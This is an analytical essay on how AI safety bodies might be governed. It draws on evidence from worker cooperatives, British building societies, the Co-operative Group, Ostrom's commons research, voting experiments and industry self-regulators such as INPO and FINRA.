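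Craig and Pencavel say they would have liked to convert randomly chosen mills into cooperatives, but they could not, so they looked at how the existing cooperatives had begun. Most dated from the decade after the Second World War, and none had started during the years of the study. Local groups of workers had usually taken the initiative, following a successful example. Craig and Pencavel found little sign that mills had become cooperatives because they were unusually suited to it, which makes their estimate more believable. But Henry Farber, in a comment printed with the paper, thought they gave too little weight to the fact that cooperatives mostly made finished plywood while most non-union mills made only veneer, the thin sheets used to make plywood.

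Testing whether the result holds more widely means looking at weaker forms of ownership. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) pooled 102 samples covering 56,984 firms in 14 countries. Most of these firms were not cooperatives, and their employees held some shares or share options, often without much say in how the firm was run. The average correlation between employee ownership and performance was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half the firms had employee ownership and performance followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen employee-owned firm would outperform a randomly chosen other firm about 52 times in 100.

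The correlation of 0.04 is reliable (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.05) but tiny. In 36 studies that compared plain averages, firms with employee ownership scored 35 percent higher than others. In 14 studies that compared firms before and after adoption, scores rose by 32 percent. O'Boyle and colleagues warn against reading much into these percentages, because they don't account for firm size or any other factor.

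Studies that follow the same firms before and after they adopt a plan control for differences between firms that don't change over time. The correlation was 0.06 in 23 such samples and 0.03 in the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. This design still fails if firms adopt a plan just as business is picking up. NCEO therefore considers the best studies to be those that also track similar firms without a plan over the same years.

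Laws that require firms to share decisions with workers offer another check, because these firms did not choose to do so. *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms* (Doucouliagos, 1995) combined 43 studies and found that such laws were associated with lower productivity. O'Boyle and colleagues report that it found stronger correlations in firms that workers owned and controlled than in ordinary firms with some form of participation. This is what one would expect if worker control mainly helps the firms that choose it. But the laws give workers far less than ownership does, so the comparison can't settle the question.

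More studies have not changed the findings much. IZA World of Labor's updated review, *Does employee ownership improve performance?*, covers more than 100 studies and finds that employee ownership generally goes with higher productivity, better pay and longer firm survival. It also reports that effects vary widely and that causation is hard to establish. Together, the studies suggest that member ownership seldom ruins a business and may help it a little. None of them measures harm to people outside the firm, which a safety body exists to reduce. Labs that volunteer for a shared tester may also already be the careful ones, in which case their good record would be weak evidence that the tester works.

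### The building societies that sold themselves

British banking provides a rougher comparison, because some mutuals (firms owned by their customers) gave up member ownership while others kept it. A building society takes in savings and lends them out as mortgages, and its savers and borrowers own it. A 1986 law allowed societies to become companies with shareholders. Abbey National did so in 1989. Halifax, the Woolwich, Alliance & Leicester and Northern Rock followed in 1997, and Bradford & Bingley in 2000.

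Members voted for conversion largely because it paid. The societies had built up reserves over generations, and nobody could take them out while a society stayed mutual. Conversion turned the reserves into shares and gave them to whoever was a member at the time. If a society with £2 billion in reserves and a million members converts, each member gets shares worth £2,000. If it stays mutual, each gets perhaps £50 a year through better interest rates. A member who expects to stay for ten years gives up £500 to gain £2,000. Much of the loss falls on people who would have joined later, and they have no vote.

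Open membership, the rule that had kept the Rochdale founders honest, made this worse. Anybody with a modest deposit could join, and many people opened accounts at societies they expected to convert, just to collect the shares.

None of the converted societies survived as an independent bank. Barclays bought the Woolwich in 2000 and Santander bought Abbey National in 2004. In 2008 the government nationalised Northern Rock and the mortgages of Bradford & Bingley, and Santander bought Alliance & Leicester. Early in 2009 Lloyds absorbed the group that Halifax had joined.

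This is a bad record, but it doesn't prove that mutual ownership would have saved the societies that converted. Managers who wanted to expand quickly had the most reason to convert, so selection also explains part of the record. Staying mutual didn't guarantee caution either. Britannia, the second-largest building society, remained member-owned and still moved about half its lending from ordinary mortgages into riskier business. In 2011 the regulator said it believed Britannia would not have survived without its 2009 merger. But Britannia was an exception among the mutuals, since no other large society had as much exposure to sub-prime loans.

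An asset lock, a founding rule that sends the reserves to a charity or another mutual if the organisation converts or closes, removes members' motive to sell. In the example, members would no longer receive the £2,000, so they would only have to decide whether a shareholder-owned bank would serve them better. Nationwide, the largest society, adopted a partial version in 1997 by making new members sign away any future windfall to charity. Existing members kept their claim, and in 1998 they rejected conversion only narrowly.

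An asset lock works only if members can't repeal it. British law now gives community interest companies, a type of social business, such a lock. The drawback is that the money stays locked in even when the organisation has outlived its purpose, as Hansmann says savings banks did.

### The Co-operative Group

The conversions had alarmed the Co-operative Group, a chain of food shops and other businesses that absorbed the Rochdale society's successor in 2007. *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (Myners, 2014) traces the Group's system of elections to a merger of two cooperative societies in 2000, when people feared that outsiders would join to force a sale. The system's designers protected the Group by making it very hard to get onto the board.

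About 7.6 million members could elect some 500 people to 45 area committees, but only about 250,000 members, or 3 percent, took part. The committees chose 100 of their own members for seven regional boards, and then 15 of those 100 for the Group's main board. Candidates had to serve two years at each level before moving up, and directors who lost a seat at a lower level also lost their seat on the main board. Independent cooperative societies elected the other five directors. Myners found that the 15 had come from a pool of only about 35 eligible people. He accepted that the system kept predators out but thought its drawbacks were unacceptable.

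The Group also owned the Co-operative Bank, which announced in June 2013 that it was £1.5 billion short of the capital it needed. The Group and the bank commissioned Sir Christopher Kelly to find out why. In *Failings in management and governance* (2014), he traced much of the trouble to the bank's 2009 merger with Britannia. The bank had wanted Britannia's branches and savers, but it also acquired £3.7 billion of corporate loans, mostly on commercial property, after what Kelly calls cursory checks on the riskiest part. It allowed £284 million for losses on those loans, but by June 2013 the losses had reached £802 million. A failed computer project added almost £300 million to the shortfall, and compensation for mis-sold insurance added more.

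The Group's board was the bank's only shareholder, so it alone, apart from the regulator, was responsible for overseeing the bank. None of the 15 regional directors had held a senior post in a bank. According to Kelly, the board seldom discussed the bank's affairs at length, and when it did challenge the managers, it usually asked about cooperative values. It appointed a chairman of the banking group who, in Kelly's view, manifestly lacked the right experience. The board had been able to bring in up to three independent professionals since 2007 but did not do so until December 2013. Tesco and Sainsbury's, which also owned banks at the time, both had people with senior banking experience on their main boards.

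The elections were not the only cause. Just after the Britannia merger, eight of the 22 directors on the bank's own board were independent, some with banking experience, and they also failed to stop the bad decisions. Kelly attributes this partly to their being a minority on a large board under an inexperienced chairman. The regulator had repeatedly warned the bank about its weak controls, but had not objected to the merger or the chairman. In 2015 it censured the bank, partly for not being open with it, as the Bank of England's *PRA censures Co-operative Bank for serious risk management and transparency failings* reports. Kelly insists that he is criticising the Group's way of choosing directors and that member control itself is sound.

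The members ended up owning much less than before. The Group gave up 70 percent of the bank in late 2013 and reported a loss of £2.5 billion for that year.

Myners had a stake in the argument because he had joined the board to carry out his review, fallen out with its elected members, and resigned after four months. Kelly reached much the same diagnosis, though he had talked to Myners and seen his interim report. Myners is most persuasive on the gap between the rhetoric of democracy and the practice. Fewer than one member in 10,000 could vote on his reforms. He also describes an elected director interrupting a discussion of a food advertising campaign to ask whether a loaf of bread would cost the same in every shop. He argues that training cannot close a knowledge gap that large, which casts doubt on the cooperative principle that relies on training.

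He proposed a main board of experienced independent directors and executives, a separate council of elected members to hold it to account, and equal votes for all individual members. John Thanassoulis objected, in Warwick Business School's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*, that without members on the main board the independent directors would be "almost unassailable", and that the Group would probably recruit them from private-sector supermarkets and banks. His objection was reasonable, since a board that nobody can remove might neglect the members as badly as the old board neglected the bank. In August 2014 the members agreed to a compromise that gave independent directors a majority and reserved three seats for directors nominated by members.

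### Which of these conditions AI safety bodies meet

The plywood mills suggest that member control works well when members are alike, and the Co-operative Group suggests that it works badly when members want quite different things and elect representatives through several layers. A body run by a few labs would be closer to the mills. But it could close itself to newcomers, as the San Francisco refuse companies did. Three established labs might find it natural to keep a fourth out, or to write entry rules that only they could meet. The old Rochdale remedy of open membership would help, as long as newcomers must accept the same tests as everybody else and cannot vote them away on arrival.

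Members also need to be able to judge what they control. Rochdale's shoppers could judge the oatmeal by tasting it, but the Group's directors could not tell whether a loan book was sound. Labs can judge safety tests, but deployers and the public mostly can't. If deployers or the public elect a testing body's directors, its board could end up like the Group's unless the rules require relevant experience. The bank's board shows why adding a few experts to a large lay board may not be enough, because they can be outvoted.

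The last condition is that the benefits and harms of a decision stay among the members. Rochdale members who voted to stock cheaper flour would have eaten it themselves. When labs run a testing body, much of the harm from a lenient test falls on outsiders, so the body fails this condition even if its members are expert and work well together. A consortium in which labs warn one another about attacks comes much closer, since a lab that hides a warning can expect others to hide theirs. Member control is a reasonable choice there, although outsiders still suffer if the warnings stop.

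The accident record of the plywood mills is a reason to doubt that members will prevent harm just because it falls on them. The workers had a strong incentive to make the mills safe, but apparently gave safety little priority. An inspector should not visit a lab-run body less often just because labs want to avoid a disaster.

Labs that control a safety body could also vote to close it and divide up its assets, much as members of some building societies voted to share out their reserves. The body would have little cash, but it would build up private test questions, records of past incidents and a name that governments trust. The labs could take the test questions and start again with a more lenient tester. An asset lock would prevent this by passing everything to a successor with the same purpose. The labs should not be able to amend that clause on their own.

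## Deciding who writes the founding rules

Labs that write their own charter can leave out any clause meant to bind them, such as an asset lock they cannot amend on their own. A designer therefore has to decide early who will write the founding rules.

The future members can write the founding rules, as the tradesmen of Rochdale did. Members know the work, can tell which rules would be unworkable, and may be more willing to follow rules they made themselves. Outsiders, such as a legislature, can write the rules instead. They can set more demanding rules than the members would set for themselves, may have seen similar charters fail, and don't have to wait for rivals to agree. Alternatively, outsiders can supply a template that fixes some clauses and lets the members adapt the rest.

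AI safety bodies are too new to show which of these three approaches works best. But people have tried all three in managing water, forests, credit and electricity, and economists have tested in experiments whether people follow a rule more readily when they have chosen it.

### Ostrom's design principles

Most of the case for letting members write the rules comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. She collected cases in which users had managed such resources themselves for a long time, although until the 1980s many scholars presumed that they could not and recommended government or private ownership. The users had no particular rule in common, but their arrangements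 tended to share eight general features, which Ostrom published as design principles in 1990.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the principles against 91 later studies. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies. For each case, they recorded whether it succeeded or failed and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the original author was unclear. They also split each of three principles into two.

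| Design principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the working rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
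| 4a. Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments do not challenge users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Small groups sit inside larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

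Principle 3 bears most directly on who writes the rules. Where users could help change the rules, 20 of 27 cases succeeded, compared with 6 of 22 where they could not. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Having a say in the rules didn't necessarily cause the success. A group whose fishery is collapsing may stop holding meetings, and a researcher will then record that it had no say. Cox and colleagues mention a similar reversal of cause and effect in a study of 95 Indian forests, where villages with a guard had worse forests. The researchers attributed this to villagers hiring guards when the forest was already in trouble. Critics also complain that a say in the rules often exists only on paper, because powerful locals or officials have taken over the meetings.

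An outsider's rule went wrong at Dhulikhel in Nepal, one of the forests in the review. The municipality banned villagers from taking anything, including the fallen twigs they burned and the leaf litter they used as animal bedding. Few people complied, monitoring was poor, and the forest came under heavy pressure. In nearby Jylachitti, households hired, paid and supervised two guards themselves, and the forest fared better.

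The principles are of limited use to the designer of a safety body for two reasons. Principle 3 supports giving members the power to change working rules, such as who may cut what and when, but it gives much less guidance on whether members should write the charter. Some of the groups in the review also rely on outsiders for the most basic matters. For example, the irrigation communities of northern New Mexico share water with one another under agreements that territorial courts reached more than a hundred years ago.

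### Irrigation in Nepal

Farmers built and run hundreds of irrigation systems in Nepal, and a government agency built and runs others. Ostrom and her colleagues started with 135 written case studies, visited 80 systems to fill in gaps and check their coding, and added cases until they had 183 farmer-managed and 48 agency-managed systems.

Farmers at the head of a canal can always get water, so the test of an irrigation system is whether farmers at the tail end can too. Ostrom reports in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that 53 percent of the farmer-managed systems predictably delivered adequate water to the tail end, compared with 11 percent of the agency-managed systems. The farmers also kept their systems in better repair and grew more crops a year on the same land. Regmi describes an earlier analysis of the team's data by Wai Fung Lam, one of Ostrom's co-authors,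 who found the same advantages, along with more trust among farmers and fewer broken rules.

An official at the Ford Foundation, which paid for much of the fieldwork, worried that the farmers' systems did better only because they were smaller. The gap remained after the team added large farmer-managed systems and small agency-managed ones, and after it adjusted for slope and other physical features. People chose where to build these systems, so other differences between the sites could still explain part of the gap, and nearly half of the farmers' systems failed the tail-end test too. But those differences would have to be large to account for an advantage of 53 to 11.

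Ostrom's explanation of why farmers did better is more useful to a designer than the gap itself. Many farmer-managed systems divert the river with a dam of mud and wood that needs repair or rebuilding every spring. The farmers near the head of the canal don't have enough labour to do this without the farmers at the tail. Because the tail-enders can refuse to help, they have influence over how the annual meeting divides the water. Where the agency had built a permanent dam of steel and concrete, the head-enders no longer needed that help, and they soaked their own fields before letting any water past. Systems with permanent dams performed worse on average than those without.

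So the farmers' rules were fair largely because those who could take the water depended on the farmers who would have gone without. Regmi makes a related point about Chitwan, a district in the south of the country. Farmers there followed their rules more closely on steep, seasonal rivers, where canals take far more work to keep open, than on easier rivers.

### Templates from outside

A template can fail because its designer doesn't find out which rules people already have. In Dang, in western Nepal, an American-funded project built a canal with permanent headworks and a cement lining in an area that five farmer-managed systems already served. The irrigation department set up a committee of users, as good practice required, but appointed none of the people who had been managing the water. Before the project, all five villages had received enough water. Afterwards, Regmi reports, only three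 received it consistently, and the old association was weaker.

Friedrich Wilhelm Raiffeisen's credit cooperatives spread through the German countryside in the second half of the nineteenth century. Their members were neighbours who were all liable for the cooperative's debts, so they had good reason to lend only to people who would repay and to chase those who didn't. Irish reformers set up cooperatives on the same model from 1894, but these never became important lenders. Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian who compared the two countries, attributes this partly to institutions the reformers didn't copy. German cooperatives had regional auditors and central banks behind them, while the Irish ones had little outside supervision and struggled to attract deposits. Irish members were also reluctant to enforce loans against their neighbours.

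American farmers did much better with a federal template. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had electricity from a power line, because private utilities doubted that rural lines would be profitable. The Rural Electrification Administration, set up in 1935, lent the money, set engineering standards and drafted a model state law for electric cooperatives. Farmers signed up their neighbours and, with one vote each, elected the boards. By the mid-1950s about nine farms in ten had power.

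Cheap federal loans probably explain a good part of that, and no comparable group of farms got the same loans without elected boards, which makes the effect of the boards hard to isolate. The federal government wrote the rules that applied everywhere, such as the legal form and wiring standards, and left local people to decide matters that varied from place to place. It also stayed on as lender and supervisor, much as the regional auditors did in Germany, while Ireland got the rules with little of that support.

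### Does choosing a rule make people follow it?

The field evidence has the same selection problem as the studies of cooperatives, since groups that vote for strict rules may contain more cooperative people. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) used a laboratory experiment that avoids this problem.

In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each student played against a randomly chosen member of the group. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points. If both defected, each earned 40. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 10 and the defector earned 60. Defecting therefore earned more whatever the other player did, and by the tenth round fewer than one student in ten cooperated.

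The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the 60 points to 48. The fine made cooperation worthwhile only for someone who trusted the other player. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating pays better when

50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 15/16, or about 94 percent. Because a player needs that much confidence, anything that changes what people expect of one another could matter a great deal.

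After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count it. If it did, the majority won, and the computer broke ties. If it didn't, the computer imposed the fine or withheld it at random. The students learned whether there would be a fine, and whether their group or the computer had decided, and then played ten more rounds. Everyone had voted, so the experimenters could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and who differed only in where it came from. In the first round after the vote, they cooperated at these rates:

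| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

Among students who wanted the fine, choosing it raised cooperation by 24 percentage points. Among those who had voted against it, a chosen fine made no difference at first. For a few rounds in the middle they also cooperated more under a chosen fine, probably because they kept meeting people who cooperated.

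Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of the vote's effect came from students learning that others in their group were on their side. They tested this in additional sessions where the computer usually imposed the fine, and told some groups that at least two of their four members had voted for it. Supporters in those groups cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, well short of the 82 percent when the vote itself imposed the fine.

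Groups that voted in the fine cooperated about 55 points more than groups that voted it down. The experimenters attributed 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to having chosen it, and 4 to the kind of students who chose it. A designer who has to impose a good rule still gets most of the benefit.

People who are given the choice may also say no. Of the 38 groups whose votes counted, 20 ended up without the fine, and in the next round they cooperated only 17.5 percent of the time. Cooperation in that round averaged 43 percent across all 38 groups, against 50 percent in the groups on which the computer imposed the fine. Over all ten rounds, the groups that had a choice cooperated more, at 37 percent against 33 percent for those that didn't. These averages are too close to give a clear reason to prefer a free vote to an imposed rule, if the vote can go either way.

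The experimenters wrote the fine, and the students only accepted or rejected it. So the experiment is better evidence about letting members ratify an outsider's draft than about letting them draft the rules.

#### The effect in a second experiment

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, went back to the same data with a method that needs no votes from the groups on which the computer imposed the fine. A raw comparison of chosen and imposed fines is misleading because groups that choose a fine contain too many of its supporters. They corrected this by weighting supporters and opponents according to their numbers among all voters, about 53 to 47. With the extra sessions included, the supporters in groups that chose the fine cooperated 80 percent of the time and the opponents 40 percent, so the corrected average was

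0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 40 ≈ 61 percent

against 48 percent where the computer imposed the fine. The effect of choosing was therefore 13 points, down from 22 in the raw comparison, and statistically significant (p = 0.04).

They then tried the method on a different task, in which 216 students at the University of York added up sets of five two-digit numbers for 20 minutes and could use the internet if they got bored. Groups of three had either a flat £8 payment or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on which to have, and the computer chose for the rest. In the groups where the computer chose, paying per answer roughly doubled the number of correct answers, from 21 to 41. After the correction, voting for payment per answer added about 3.5 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An uncorrected comparison would have shown a significant gain of 6.8.

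Choosing may still affect effort, since the margin of error is wide enough to allow a gain of about a fifth. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the difference between the two experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's pay depended heavily on whether the other player cooperated, but in the adding task it didn't depend on what anyone else did. If voting for a rule works by making people expect others to follow it, it should have little effect when their pay doesn't depend on others. An earlier experiment by different researchers found that workers produced more under a pay scheme they had chosen, and in that experiment pay depended on other people's results.

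Both experiments used small groups of students, who played for about half an hour in one and under 80 minutes in the other. The 2010 team doubted whether their result would hold for a state or a nation. A body with five or six member labs is closer to their groups in size, but not in most other respects.

### When members cannot agree

*Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, Dal Bó's review of voting experiments, describes a study in which groups of seven shared a resource and could vote to limit what each member took. Under majority rule, only five of nine groups agreed on any limit. In the last round, 60 percent of the limits adopted let four members use the resource and shut out the other three. Groups that needed unanimity agreed on a limit in three cases of four, and those limits were always equal. There were too few groups to be sure that unanimity works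 better, but the exclusion under majority rule illustrates the risk of letting three or four large labs write the entry rules for everyone else.

Differences between members make agreement harder. When half the members of a group had higher costs than the other half, the group passed fewer limits, overused the resource more and earned less. Labs differ at least that much. A week's delay harms a lab with only months of cash left far more than one with revenue from a search engine.

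A lab might also leave a voluntary safety body if other labs could benefit from it without joining. In an experiment where people could join a body that made its members contribute to a common fund, many joined, but many were unwilling to stay when others remained outside and benefited without contributing.

Sometimes members vote badly only because they haven't understood the choice. Dal Bó let 80 students vote on whether to abolish the option to defect. Of those who saw the payoffs in a table, 75 percent voted to abolish it, compared with 57 percent of the others. Outsiders can help a good deal by clearly explaining what each rule would do.

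Rules imposed by outsiders can fail too, especially when enforcement is weak. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues ran a forest-use game in ten Colombian villages. In five, the villagers could talk face to face between rounds. In the other five, the experimenters imposed the limit that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the imposed limit took more from the forest in the game than those who could talk. A legislature's AI rules might work no better than an agreement among the labs if there are few inspectors to enforce them.

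### From farmers to labs

Some of the case for member-written rules also applies to AI. Labs know their models as farmers know their canals, and a legislator who wrote a test procedure without them might well produce something like the ban on fallen twigs. There are few frontier labs, and their leaders know one another and can meet. According to *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, a group can decide who belongs only if its members know one another and communicate.

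The effect of choosing probably carries over too, at least for some rules. A lab that spends six weeks testing a model loses ground if its rivals release theirs untested, so its willingness to wait depends on what it expects them to do. That situation is much more like the prisoner's dilemma than the adding task. A vote among the labs could persuade each that the others meant to comply. A vote would add little for a rule about how a lab stores its own records, because that doesn't depend on rivals.

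If labs write the rules, outsiders bear much of the harm from bad ones, as they do when labs control the board. Farmers who write a bad water rule, by contrast, go short of water themselves. Even among farmers in Nepal, self-government protected those at the tail end only while those at the head end depended on their labour. Once the steel dam went in, nobody needed that labour, and the tail-enders' interests became easy to ignore. Outsiders are in the same position because labs don't need their labour either.

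Under Principle 3, most people *affected* by the rules should be able to help change them. In a village irrigation system these people are the farmers, but for a body that tests frontier models they include a large part of the public. A charter that only labs can write or change therefore does not satisfy the principle, even if the labs make their decisions democratically.

The principle on monitors needs the same care. The cases in which monitors answered to users did very well, but those users would have suffered from lax monitoring. Monitors who answer only to labs would answer to people who often gain from it.

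Labs can reply that they are all harmed by one another's accidents, because a disaster at one lab would bring lawsuits, frightened customers and harsh laws for all of them. American nuclear operators came to think about reactor accidents in much this way. The reply is partly right, but its strength depends on how much of the harm falls on the industry. Suppose a stricter test would cost the labs $200 million a year in delay and prevent $500 million a year in expected harm. If a fifth of that harm would fall on the labs, the test would save them only $100 million, and they would reject it. They would want the test only if their share of the harm rose above 40 percent.

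A spectacular accident might well pass that mark, but harms that build up slowly or that nobody can trace to a particular model almost certainly would not. An accident also has to become public before it can damage the whole industry, so labs could limit the shared damage by keeping accidents quiet as well as by preventing them. The prospect of shared damage is therefore a good reason to expect labs to write serious rules against disasters that would make the news, but it doesn't justify letting them decide what they must disclose.

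Getting labs' consent is worth a modest loosening of the rules, but not much more. If labs complied 61 percent of the time with a rule they had chosen and 48 percent of the time with an imposed one, as the students did after the correction, the chosen rule would prevent as much harm as long as it was at least 78 percent as strict. These figures are not a forecast for AI labs, and serious inspection could narrow the gap in compliance, but they give a rough sense of the tradeoff.

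Ostrom meant the principles for resources that a community can manage, as *Past management affects success of current joint forestry management institutions in Tajikistan* points out, and other researchers have proposed changes for larger resources. Prosocial World (2013) describes a paper in which Ostrom, David Sloan Wilson and Michael Cox applied the principles to schools and neighbourhood groups. Groups that followed the principles more closely did better, but the researchers needed extra principles to explain all the differences between groups.

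The template looks like the best of the three options for a body that tests frontier models. Outsiders would write the clauses on the body's purpose, the dangers it must test for, what it must publish and who can amend the charter, because the labs' interests differ from the public's on these points. The labs would draft the procedures, which require knowledge that only they have in any depth, and would vote on the result. In a consortium that only passes warnings between labs, where member control is reasonable, the members could write nearly all of the rules.

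### A checklist for choosing

1. Who suffers if the rules are too weak? If it is mainly the people who would write them, let them write them. If it is mainly somebody else, outsiders should write at least the clauses on purpose, minimum duties, disclosure and amendment.

2. Who knows enough to write rules that people can follow? If only the members do, let them draft the working procedures, and give an outsider with technical staff the power to send a draft back.

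3. What rules are the members already using? Find out before writing anything, and bring in the people who run the existing arrangements. The committee in Dang left them out.

4. Does each member's willingness to comply depend on what the others will do? If it does, hold a vote on the rules, even if outsiders drafted them, and publish the result. If it doesn't, a vote may still be fair, but don't count on it to improve compliance.

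5. What happens if the members vote no, or are still arguing a year later? Settle this before the vote. An outsider's draft that takes effect on a fixed date gives the members a reason to agree on something better. Without one, the likeliest outcome may be no rule at all.

6. Can a majority write rules that hurt a minority or keep newcomers out? If so, require the same rules for every member and have an outsider approve the conditions of entry. Unanimity would also protect the minority, but it lets any one lab block everything, so it is safe only with a default like the one above.

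7. What did the model rely on where it worked? If the answer includes auditors, a lender or a court, provide those as well, and budget for them from the start. A designer who copies FINRA's rulebook without a supervising agency behind it could easily repeat the Irish mistake.

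## Choosing between member-run and outside-run safety enforcement

Somebody still has to enforce the rules that outsiders write and labs approve. The labs could inspect and penalise one another, or outsiders could inspect and penalise them. American industries have tried both approaches, and four of their enforcement schemes have records worth comparing.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants for the companies that run them. Responsible Care is a safety and environmental code that the chemical industry's trade association requires its members to follow. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Those firms used to inspect one another. FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that Hassabis wants to copy for AI, works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the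 stock market.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | PCAOB | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the founding rules | The nuclear utilities | The trade association | Congress | The industry, under a federal statute |
| Appoint and remove the board | Member companies, whose chief executives fill it | Member companies, whose executives run the association | The SEC | Brokerage firms elect some governors. The board picks the outsiders, who must outnumber the industry's governors. |
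| Supply the money | Members, through dues that the board sets | Members, through dues | Mostly listed companies, through fees that the SEC approves | Brokerage firms, through fees |
| Change the rules later | The board | The association | The board, with the SEC's approval | The board, with the SEC's approval. The SEC can also rewrite the rules itself. |
| Heaviest sanction | Suspension of membership | Expulsion from the association | A ban on auditing listed companies | Expulsion from the brokerage business |

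INPO and Responsible Care look almost the same in their charters, but their records differ a good deal, and much of the difference comes from other factors.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It was one company's reactor, but the public's reaction kept the whole American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011). The commission was looking for a model that the oil industry could copy.

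The utilities founded INPO that December. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* explains why they accepted one another's inspectors. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives believed a disaster at any plant would hurt every utility, so well-run utilities had a selfish reason to make badly run ones improve.

Around 2010, an INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, where they watched crews handle simulated emergencies, and another week or two on the report. INPO still reviews each plant about every two years, though on alternate visits it now sends smaller teams to plants that perform well.

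INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* calls this a forced ranking from best to worst. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. When the oil spill commission reported, about 40 percent of plants had a 1 and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

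The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, insures them against damage to their own plants. It sees the grades and charges the best plants less. It also requires each customer to belong to INPO or prove that it has equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and the commission expected that any that did would soon risk losing its cover.

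This insurance covers the owners' losses but not their neighbours'. If an accident harms the public, the federal Price-Anderson Act limits what the plant's owner must pay and makes the other reactor owners share the bill. In *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), Dubin and Rothwell argued that charging owners of riskier reactors more would improve safety more than charging every owner equally. INPO's grades therefore affected the price of insuring only against the harm that utilities already had the most reason to avoid.

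INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO keeps plants' results confidential because it thinks staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. But if it learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility doesn't report the violation, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO needed that regulator, the NRC, because it could not shut the reactors down itself. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent letters and scheduled extra inspections and meetings, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut on March 31, 1987, 27 months later. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, while *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia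 Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), written by the NRC's head of operations, describes an order that followed the agency's own investigation. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, an INPO panel condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The company also paid a fine that the NRC (1988) described as the largest ever for a utility.

The industry's safety record has improved greatly since then. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* reports that worker radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows, though emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024.

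It is unclear how much of this INPO caused, because every American reactor operator belongs to it, leaving no similar plants for comparison. Even a report by the industry's trade association, NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), divides the credit among the utilities' own culture, a strong NRC, INPO and a change in how the NRC weighs risks. Peer inspectors also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid at one spot. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it, and INPO started special inspections for such leaks the next year.

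#### What happened when reactors changed owners

There is better evidence on whether profit-seeking owners neglect safety. Starting in the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at these reactors and at those the utilities kept over the same years. The sold reactors produced more electricity, yet they had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise.

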